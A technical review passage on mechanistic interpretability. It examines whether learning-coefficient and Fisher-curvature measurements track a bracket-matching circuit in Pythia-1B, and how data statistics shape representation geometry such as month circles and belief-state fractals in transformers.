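The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and a feed-forward network, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn. They also restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. After further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components:

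| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward network and all eight heads of the first layer | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | Feed-forward networks of the next five layers, and three heads | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in later layers | Find the type of bracket to close |
| 4 | One feed-forward network | Select the matching closing bracket |
| 5 | Feed-forward networks of the last three layers | Adjust the final prediction |

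For their main test, Ji and colleagues fitted a 24-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that encodes the contents of the stack, for six positions and four bracket types. When they deleted this subspace from the outputs of the eight second-stage components, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that these components work by representing the stack.

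The description of the circuit is incomplete. When 24 components could write only to the subspaces the researchers had identified, the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. Components also changed roles during training. In a version of the task with two bracket types, Ji and colleagues followed three heads in the eighth layer, and a different one helped most at each of steps 1,000, 3,000 and 143,000. The list of 26 therefore describes the finished model better than the earlier checkpoints.

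### What the geometric measurements count

To measure the geometry, Ji and colleagues change one component's weights slightly and compare the model's new predictions on bracket strings with its original ones. Their loss, K, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. K is zero at the checkpoint and positive wherever the predictions change, so every checkpoint is a minimum of K, even in the middle of training. This avoids the problem of estimating λ at a point where the loss is still sloping.

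Let μᵢ be the curvatures of K along the component's independent directions, which are the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix. If K is exactly quadratic, the estimate of λ is

q = ½ Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

Here s = τr², where τ plays the role of nβ in the estimator of Lau and colleagues, and r sets how far the weights can move, relative to the typical weight in the same matrix. When s is very small, q is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace. When s is large, every direction with curvature well above 1/s contributes ½, so q counts constrained directions. Two imaginary components, P and Q, show the difference:

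| Component | Curvatures | Fisher trace | q at s = 0.0001 | q at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 in each of two directions | 100 | 0.0050 | 1.0 |
| P, with its curvatures doubled | 100 in each of two directions | 200 | 0.0099 | 1.0 |
| Q | 1 in each of ten directions | 10 | 0.0005 | 5.0 |

P ranks above Q at one setting of the formula and below Q at the other. Doubling P's curvatures doubles its trace but doesn't change its count.

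In Pythia-1B, each tenfold increase in s from 10,000 to 1,000,000 roughly quadrupled the count of constrained directions, so the count depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold. If the model had a clear gap between constrained and free directions, the count would have leveled off as s increased.

The quartic term measures how K departs from a quadratic bowl. In the loss ½w² + cw⁴, the curvature at the minimum is 1 for every c, so curvature can't reveal c. SLT could therefore add information that curvature misses. But when Ji and colleagues kept the weights within a region where predictions hardly changed, the quartic term made up only about 0.03% of the estimate of λ at s = 10,000. Within that region, the estimate depended almost entirely on the Fisher matrix, which researchers already used to measure how important parameters are.

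For the ablation effect, Ji and colleagues set a component's output to zero and again measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions.

### Samples that leave the neighbourhood

Researchers usually estimate λ in large models with SGLD, whose samples should stay close to the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked whether they do. In their first settings for a single attention head, each step added noise with variance 0.000025 to every weight. After 160 steps, the noise alone would move a weight by about √(160 × 0.000025) ≈ 0.063. Across all components and checkpoints, the predicted movement was typically 2.6 times the size of a typical weight.

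They then measured the movement directly for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two runs each:

| Sampler settings | Movement relative to a typical weight | Runs that ended with predictions preserved | Loss in the full-model run (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak spring (γ of 0.1 or less) | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard spring (γ = 100), small steps | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
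| Standard spring, steps ten times larger | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Very strong spring (γ = 1,000,000) | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the first setting practically destroyed the model's ability to predict tokens. With the standard spring and small steps, the loss fell below its starting value because the sampler was also training the model on a small set of strings. Most of the resulting estimates of λ were negative.

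Tightening the spring doesn't solve the problem. Ji and colleagues calculate that γ would have to be about 700,000 to keep the movement within 5% of a typical weight. At that strength, the spring and the noise determine where the samples go, and the loss has almost no influence. The average rise in loss then reflects the Fisher trace, not the number of constrained directions. The samples moved too far here, but probably not far enough in the exactly solved models discussed earlier.

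Estimates from such distant samples can look informative when they only track the model's own loss, L. If sampling always raises the loss to roughly the same high value C, the estimate is about nβ(C − L), which rises during training as L falls. In the runs with the very weak spring, the full-model estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the model's loss over the 154 checkpoints. But a constant C explained much less of the variation after step 2,000, so it can't be the whole explanation.

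For single components, estimates from the distant samples did rise with the accuracy of a linear probe (a simple readout fitted to the activations) for the distance back to the matching opening bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after adjusting for other trends, higher than for any of the local measurements. But changes in the estimates and in probe accuracy from one checkpoint to the next were almost uncorrelated (0.02), so the estimates couldn't show when the representation of that distance was forming. Ji and colleagues tested only Pythia-1B, and samples in much smaller networks may stay closer to the trained weights.

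### Whether the geometry follows the circuit during training

For the main comparison, Ji and colleagues took their own samples within the region where predictions hardly change, and calculated the Fisher curvatures at every checkpoint. For each component, they then correlated changes in the geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the ablation effect. They used rank correlations and adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For every quantity except the trace itself, they also adjusted for the trace. The table gives medians over components:

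| Quantity | All components, own ablation effect | All components, typical ablation effect across the model | Circuit components, own effect | Other components, own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at s = 1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quartic term | −0.07 | not given | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Curvature when scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

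A component's Fisher trace changes along with its ablation effect, but mainly because of a trend shared by the whole model. The trace follows the median ablation effect of all 144 components almost as well as it follows the component's own. It does contain some information specific to the component, since for 82% of components the trace matched their own effect better than it typically matched another component's.

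One reason is that a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. For 33 components, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from different checkpoints. A component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its trace. The weights upstream of it, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, accounted for 44%. The refined λ that Wang and colleagues measured for single heads also depends on the frozen weights around them, so it can change even when the head itself does not.

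The count is more specific to each component, but it hardly tracks the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain this as they do the doubled curvatures of P. As a circuit component becomes more important, its effect grows along directions that the data already constrain, so the trace rises and the count stays the same. Because λ is itself a count, it could detect the first appearance of a mechanism but miss most of its later growth.

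The measure in the last row of the table gives by far the closest match. It is how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. Setting the output to zero is the same intervention at full strength, so the agreement is less surprising than it looks. Ji and colleagues consider the measure useful because it needs no choice of replacement value, but it doesn't require a theory of degeneracy either.

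Measuring components one at a time can also miss a function that several of them share. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while removing them one at a time lowered it by a total of only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). Geometry measured on pairs did better, though the match was weak. For circuit pairs, it correlated at 0.14–0.16 with how much the joint ablation effect differed from the separate effects, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

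### The ranking in the finished model

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated λ with a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move, so its samples follow the intended distribution. The estimates ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64 overall, 0.80 among feed-forward networks and 0.51 among heads. At the chosen setting, s = 10, the estimates gave almost the same ranking as the Fisher trace, so their agreement with ablation mostly reflects total curvature.

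On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, against 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had not used natural text to identify the circuit. The stack subspace does matter in natural text, since deleting it lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The result also depends on the units used to measure how far each weight moves. In the main experiment, larger weights could move further. When Ji and colleagues let every weight move by the same absolute amount, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true λ doesn't depend on the units, but an estimate made at a finite distance does, and no theorem determines which units to use.

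### Detecting a circuit while it forms

Besides the shared trend and the weak match inside the circuit, the choice of data also makes it harder to use λ to detect a new circuit. The measurements used bracket strings and scored only closing brackets, so the experimenters had already decided which ability to look for. Detecting an unknown ability would require a broader dataset, and the weak agreement on natural text gives little reason to expect the same correspondence on such data.

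Ji and colleagues list the study's main limitations as its use of one model, one artificial task, one set of inputs and fixed units. But they repeated the measurements for 33 components on a second set of bracket strings and found nearly the same curves, so the curves are unlikely to be an accident of the first set. The study also doesn't show how λ would behave during an abrupt transition, such as the formation of induction heads, because the model's bracket completion improved gradually.

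An informal experiment posted online examined abrupt transitions in 20 superposition networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds. Only about a quarter showed a clear plateau followed by a jump, when the weights began to use both hidden dimensions fully. In those runs, the estimated λ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features had appeared much earlier, around step 700, so the higher λ coincided with a later rearrangement.

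The same experimenter found that λ drifted about three times as much in networks trained on denser data as in the standard networks. The networks with denser data learned just two features and had no superposition. The post treats this as refuting the idea that changes in λ track circuits, which goes too far, because learning two features also changes a network's structure, and changing the data can change the scale of the estimates. Still, as with the sorting transformers, a change in λ was not enough by itself to identify a transition.

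### Compression in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested λ at a larger scale without reference to any circuit. Since a low λ means more room around a solution, one should be able to store its weights less precisely. They argue that keeping the rise in loss below ε takes about

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight in a model with d weights. For two weights and ε = 1/256, that is four bits each if λ = 1 and two bits each if λ = ½.

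They rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of values, and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number increased almost linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of at least 0.98. They chose which checkpoints to include in each fit. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, is linear in λ, but the fits they describe use the number of values itself. The two relationships can be hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

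Other kinds of compression matched λ less closely. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the largest model stopped following the pattern late in training. Adding noise of the same absolute size to every weight gave more complicated results, possibly because the weights changed size during training.

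In Pythia-1B, λ and the required precision both rose during training, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than Urdshals and colleagues suggest. They present it as an independent check that the estimates carry real information about large models, but any quantity that rises steadily would correlate with both. Plotting the precision against the training step, for example, gave curves of similar shape. Comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints, as Ji and colleagues did, would be a stricter test.

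It is also unclear whether the samples stayed local. Urdshals and colleagues used a version of SGLD that adjusts the step size for each weight, so the distances measured in Pythia-1B don't directly apply to their samples. They acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true λ. The only theoretically justified value of β was too small for stable estimates, so they used a different one.

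## Representation shapes that follow from the statistics of the data

Some theories predict, from the statistics of the training data, how a network will represent its inputs. They don't require sampling the loss landscape. They are more about features than circuits, because they predict where related inputs will lie relative to one another in the network's activations.

In the best-known example from language models, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by using sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. Both models learned from ordinary text, not from tables of modular sums, so the circles need a different explanation from the Fourier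 features in modular addition.

### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often words occur near one another. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text. They define the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

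An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.

The theory starts from word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than transformers. They learn one vector for each word from co-occurrence alone. In 2025, Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese showed that these models learn the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Linear networks similarly learn the strongest modes of their data first.

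The remaining step is to find the eigenvectors. Suppose that co-occurrence between seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.25 for opposite ones. The eigenvectors are then:

| Pattern | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
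| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

We can check the cosine by multiplying it by spring's row of M, (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5). This gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is 0.75 times the cosine's entry for spring. The other rows work the same way.

The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it doesn't separate them. The cosine and sine patterns place the seasons at (0.61, 0), (0, 0.61), (−0.61, 0) and (0, −0.61), which are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. The alternating pattern moves them alternately up and down by 0.25 in a third direction, which gives the circle a ripple.

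Longer cycles also have sines and cosines as eigenvectors, because shifting every word one place along the cycle leaves M unchanged. This symmetry argument holds, unlike the one for modular addition, because the symmetry is in the word statistics and not in the network.

The circle dominates in the first example because co-occurrence falls with distance. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this. If M were 0.25 for neighbouring seasons and 0.5 for opposite ones, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1 and the circle only 0.5, so the strongest component would separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

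### How closely real models match

Karkada and colleagues found that M falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months or two historical years. This gives a formula for the whole curve with one adjustable number, σ, which sets how slowly M falls. If the year is scaled to length 2, the wave that repeats n times a year has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + π²n²σ²), in the limit of many evenly spaced words. For σ = 1, the second wave has 52% of the amplitude of the first, and the third has 35%.

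Historical years don't wrap around, so the same method predicts an open curve for them. It also predicts how the error of a linear readout of the year shrinks as the readout uses more components. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched both predictions. The curves and dot products predicted for the month and year vectors also closely resembled those inside a large language model. US states are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors for states numerically and found good but less exact agreement.

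They then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, deleting only 144 of the matrix's roughly 625 million entries. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words depend on the season ("ski" is more common near "December" than near "August"), and these words are enough to reconstruct the calendar. Deleting sentences that mention two months would therefore probably not prevent the circle, whereas removing the training signal from repeated phrases did prevent induction heads.

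The proofs cover word embeddings but not transformers, which also adapt each word's representation to its context. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt made clear that it was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. The theory doesn't explain this change. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, with musical chords and celestial objects as examples, but it too only suggests that the rule might hold for the activations of large language models.

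### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, start from the process that generates the data. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. After token x it becomes

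η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state.

One of their examples repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 1, 0, 1 updates as follows:

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random bit comes next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
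|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first 1 is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as to be a random bit. A random bit follows the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 follows a random bit, which gives the probabilities in the second row.

The probabilities in each row add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to represent such beliefs differently, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

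Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states that each favour a different token. An observer never becomes certain of the state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and fitted a linear regression from the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre. The fractal was also less clear at earlier checkpoints, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

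Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out a weakness of Mess3 as a test. Its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal.

A second process gives better evidence. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all the layers to get this match, because no single layer contained the whole shape.

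### How attention changes the figure

An observer updates beliefs one token at a time, while attention combines all earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined how one-layer transformers handle this difference on Mess3 data. After the attention layer, the representations formed a different fractal from the correct one. The feed-forward layer then transformed it into approximately the correct fractal.

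They explain the first fractal with a simpler update, which starts from the initial probabilities and adds a separate correction for each token, calculated as if the observer had seen only that token. This usually distorts the beliefs. In the small example above, two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by a random 1, so the full update gives (1, 0, 0), meaning the fixed 0 is certain to come next. The second 1 alone gives (1/3, 0, 2/3), and the first 1 alone, moved forward one step, gives (2/3, 1/3, 0). Adding both corrections to the initial probabilities gives (2/3, 0, 1/3).

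In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each further step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states. At x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so attention to a token should fall by 45% with each step back, and the trained network's attention followed this pattern closely. If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce the alternating signs, but two heads with opposite outputs can. Networks with one head performed worse on such data, and networks with two heads learned the predicted solution.

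This account links the data to what particular components do, which the original belief theory does not. Piotrowski and colleagues noticed the decay of attention in trained networks before they derived the rest of the pattern from it, so their account of the decay is partly post hoc. The need for a second head is a clearer prediction, because it follows from the transition probabilities and the limits of attention. The predicted figure fits best when each state's bias toward its own token is weak to moderate. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't derive the feed-forward layer's transformation, and they leave open why gradient descent arrives at these circuits.

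### What the data leave undetermined

Both theories can predict a representation's coordinates before anyone trains the network. Estimates of λ require a trained network, and they have not predicted coordinates in any of the earlier cases. However, applying the belief theory requires knowing the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for natural text.

The information a network needs also doesn't determine how the network will store it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task with the two random bits perfectly, but whose activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction alone therefore does not require the linear figures seen in trained networks, and their presence is an empirical finding.

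When the data come from several independent processes, a network can represent them jointly or separately. With two processes that have two hidden states each, a joint belief about the four combinations is a point in a tetrahedron, which takes three dimensions. Storing one probability for each process takes only two. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers represent the processes separately, in perpendicular directions.

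*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in simulated agents that respond to each other. If two agents have three hidden states each and one of them chooses among three actions, a joint belief can need 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need at most ten. For processes that divide in this way, a network with the lowest possible loss needs fewer dimensions than Shai and colleagues (2024) expected, which was one for each state of the smallest generating model.

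Both forms contain the same information, so the preference for separate beliefs must come from the architecture, the optimiser or the shape of the loss. Estimating λ for networks that use each form would test whether the geometric theory can explain the preference.

Neither theory predicts when a shape will appear in a transformer. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps and measured the error of a linear readout in recovering the correct beliefs. After an early phase, the error fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this network was approaching a nearby shape that it could represent, because a transformer of finite size can't calculate the beliefs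 exactly. The Bayesian shape may therefore closely approximate what the network learns without being its final state.

### Shapes that a network may not use

A linear probe, such as the regressions above, can recover a shape from activations even if the network doesn't use it. As with circuits, only an intervention can show that the network uses the shape. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds two more checks. An untrained transformer should not give the same result, and the proposed states should predict how the network moves between states on new sequences.

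Engels and colleagues report interventions in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B relied on the circle of weekdays to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Feucht and others as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. According to the title of the Feucht paper, Llama uses base-10 addition instead. The co-occurrence theory predicts a circle in either case, so it can't determine whether a model calculates with one.

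Gupta and colleagues also tested whether points between two weekday representations in Llama-3.1-8B mean anything. They drew a smooth ring through the seven representations and moved an early-layer activation around it in equal steps. The model's later activations and output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

Engels and colleagues found that mentioning a time of day shifted the representation towards a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Adding "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it along a direction that separates late from early times changed the prediction by one to two hours.

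This doesn't contradict the co-occurrence theory, which predicts where the seven words lie. The curve between them is an interpolation, and steering a model along it may pass through activations that the model never produces on real text.

Belief representations have passed stronger tests in small networks. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced a network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left its belief about the other agent unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the intended one. The edit worked less well for some of the processes they tried.

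Balcells and colleagues tested six open language models on 40 hidden Markov models, selected partly because the language models could predict them well. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters from one of these processes, without further training. Linear probes recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For most processes, sequences with only short-range structure also gave high values, so these figures overstate how much the models track the hidden state.

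Balcells and colleagues also changed the beliefs at the last ten positions. In later layers, this moved the output towards the prediction implied by the new belief, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. But a belief determines the next-token prediction, so the intervention changes both. To separate the two, they moved activations in directions that change the belief but not the next-token prediction. Later layers carried the change forward, but the researchers could not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the current token.

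For natural text, nobody knows the correct beliefs, so researchers first have to find candidate shapes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched for groups of features that form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Such a shape can also arise without representing a mixture of beliefs, when each feature covers a different range of one ordinary variable. Only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test, and the paper treats even that result as preliminary.
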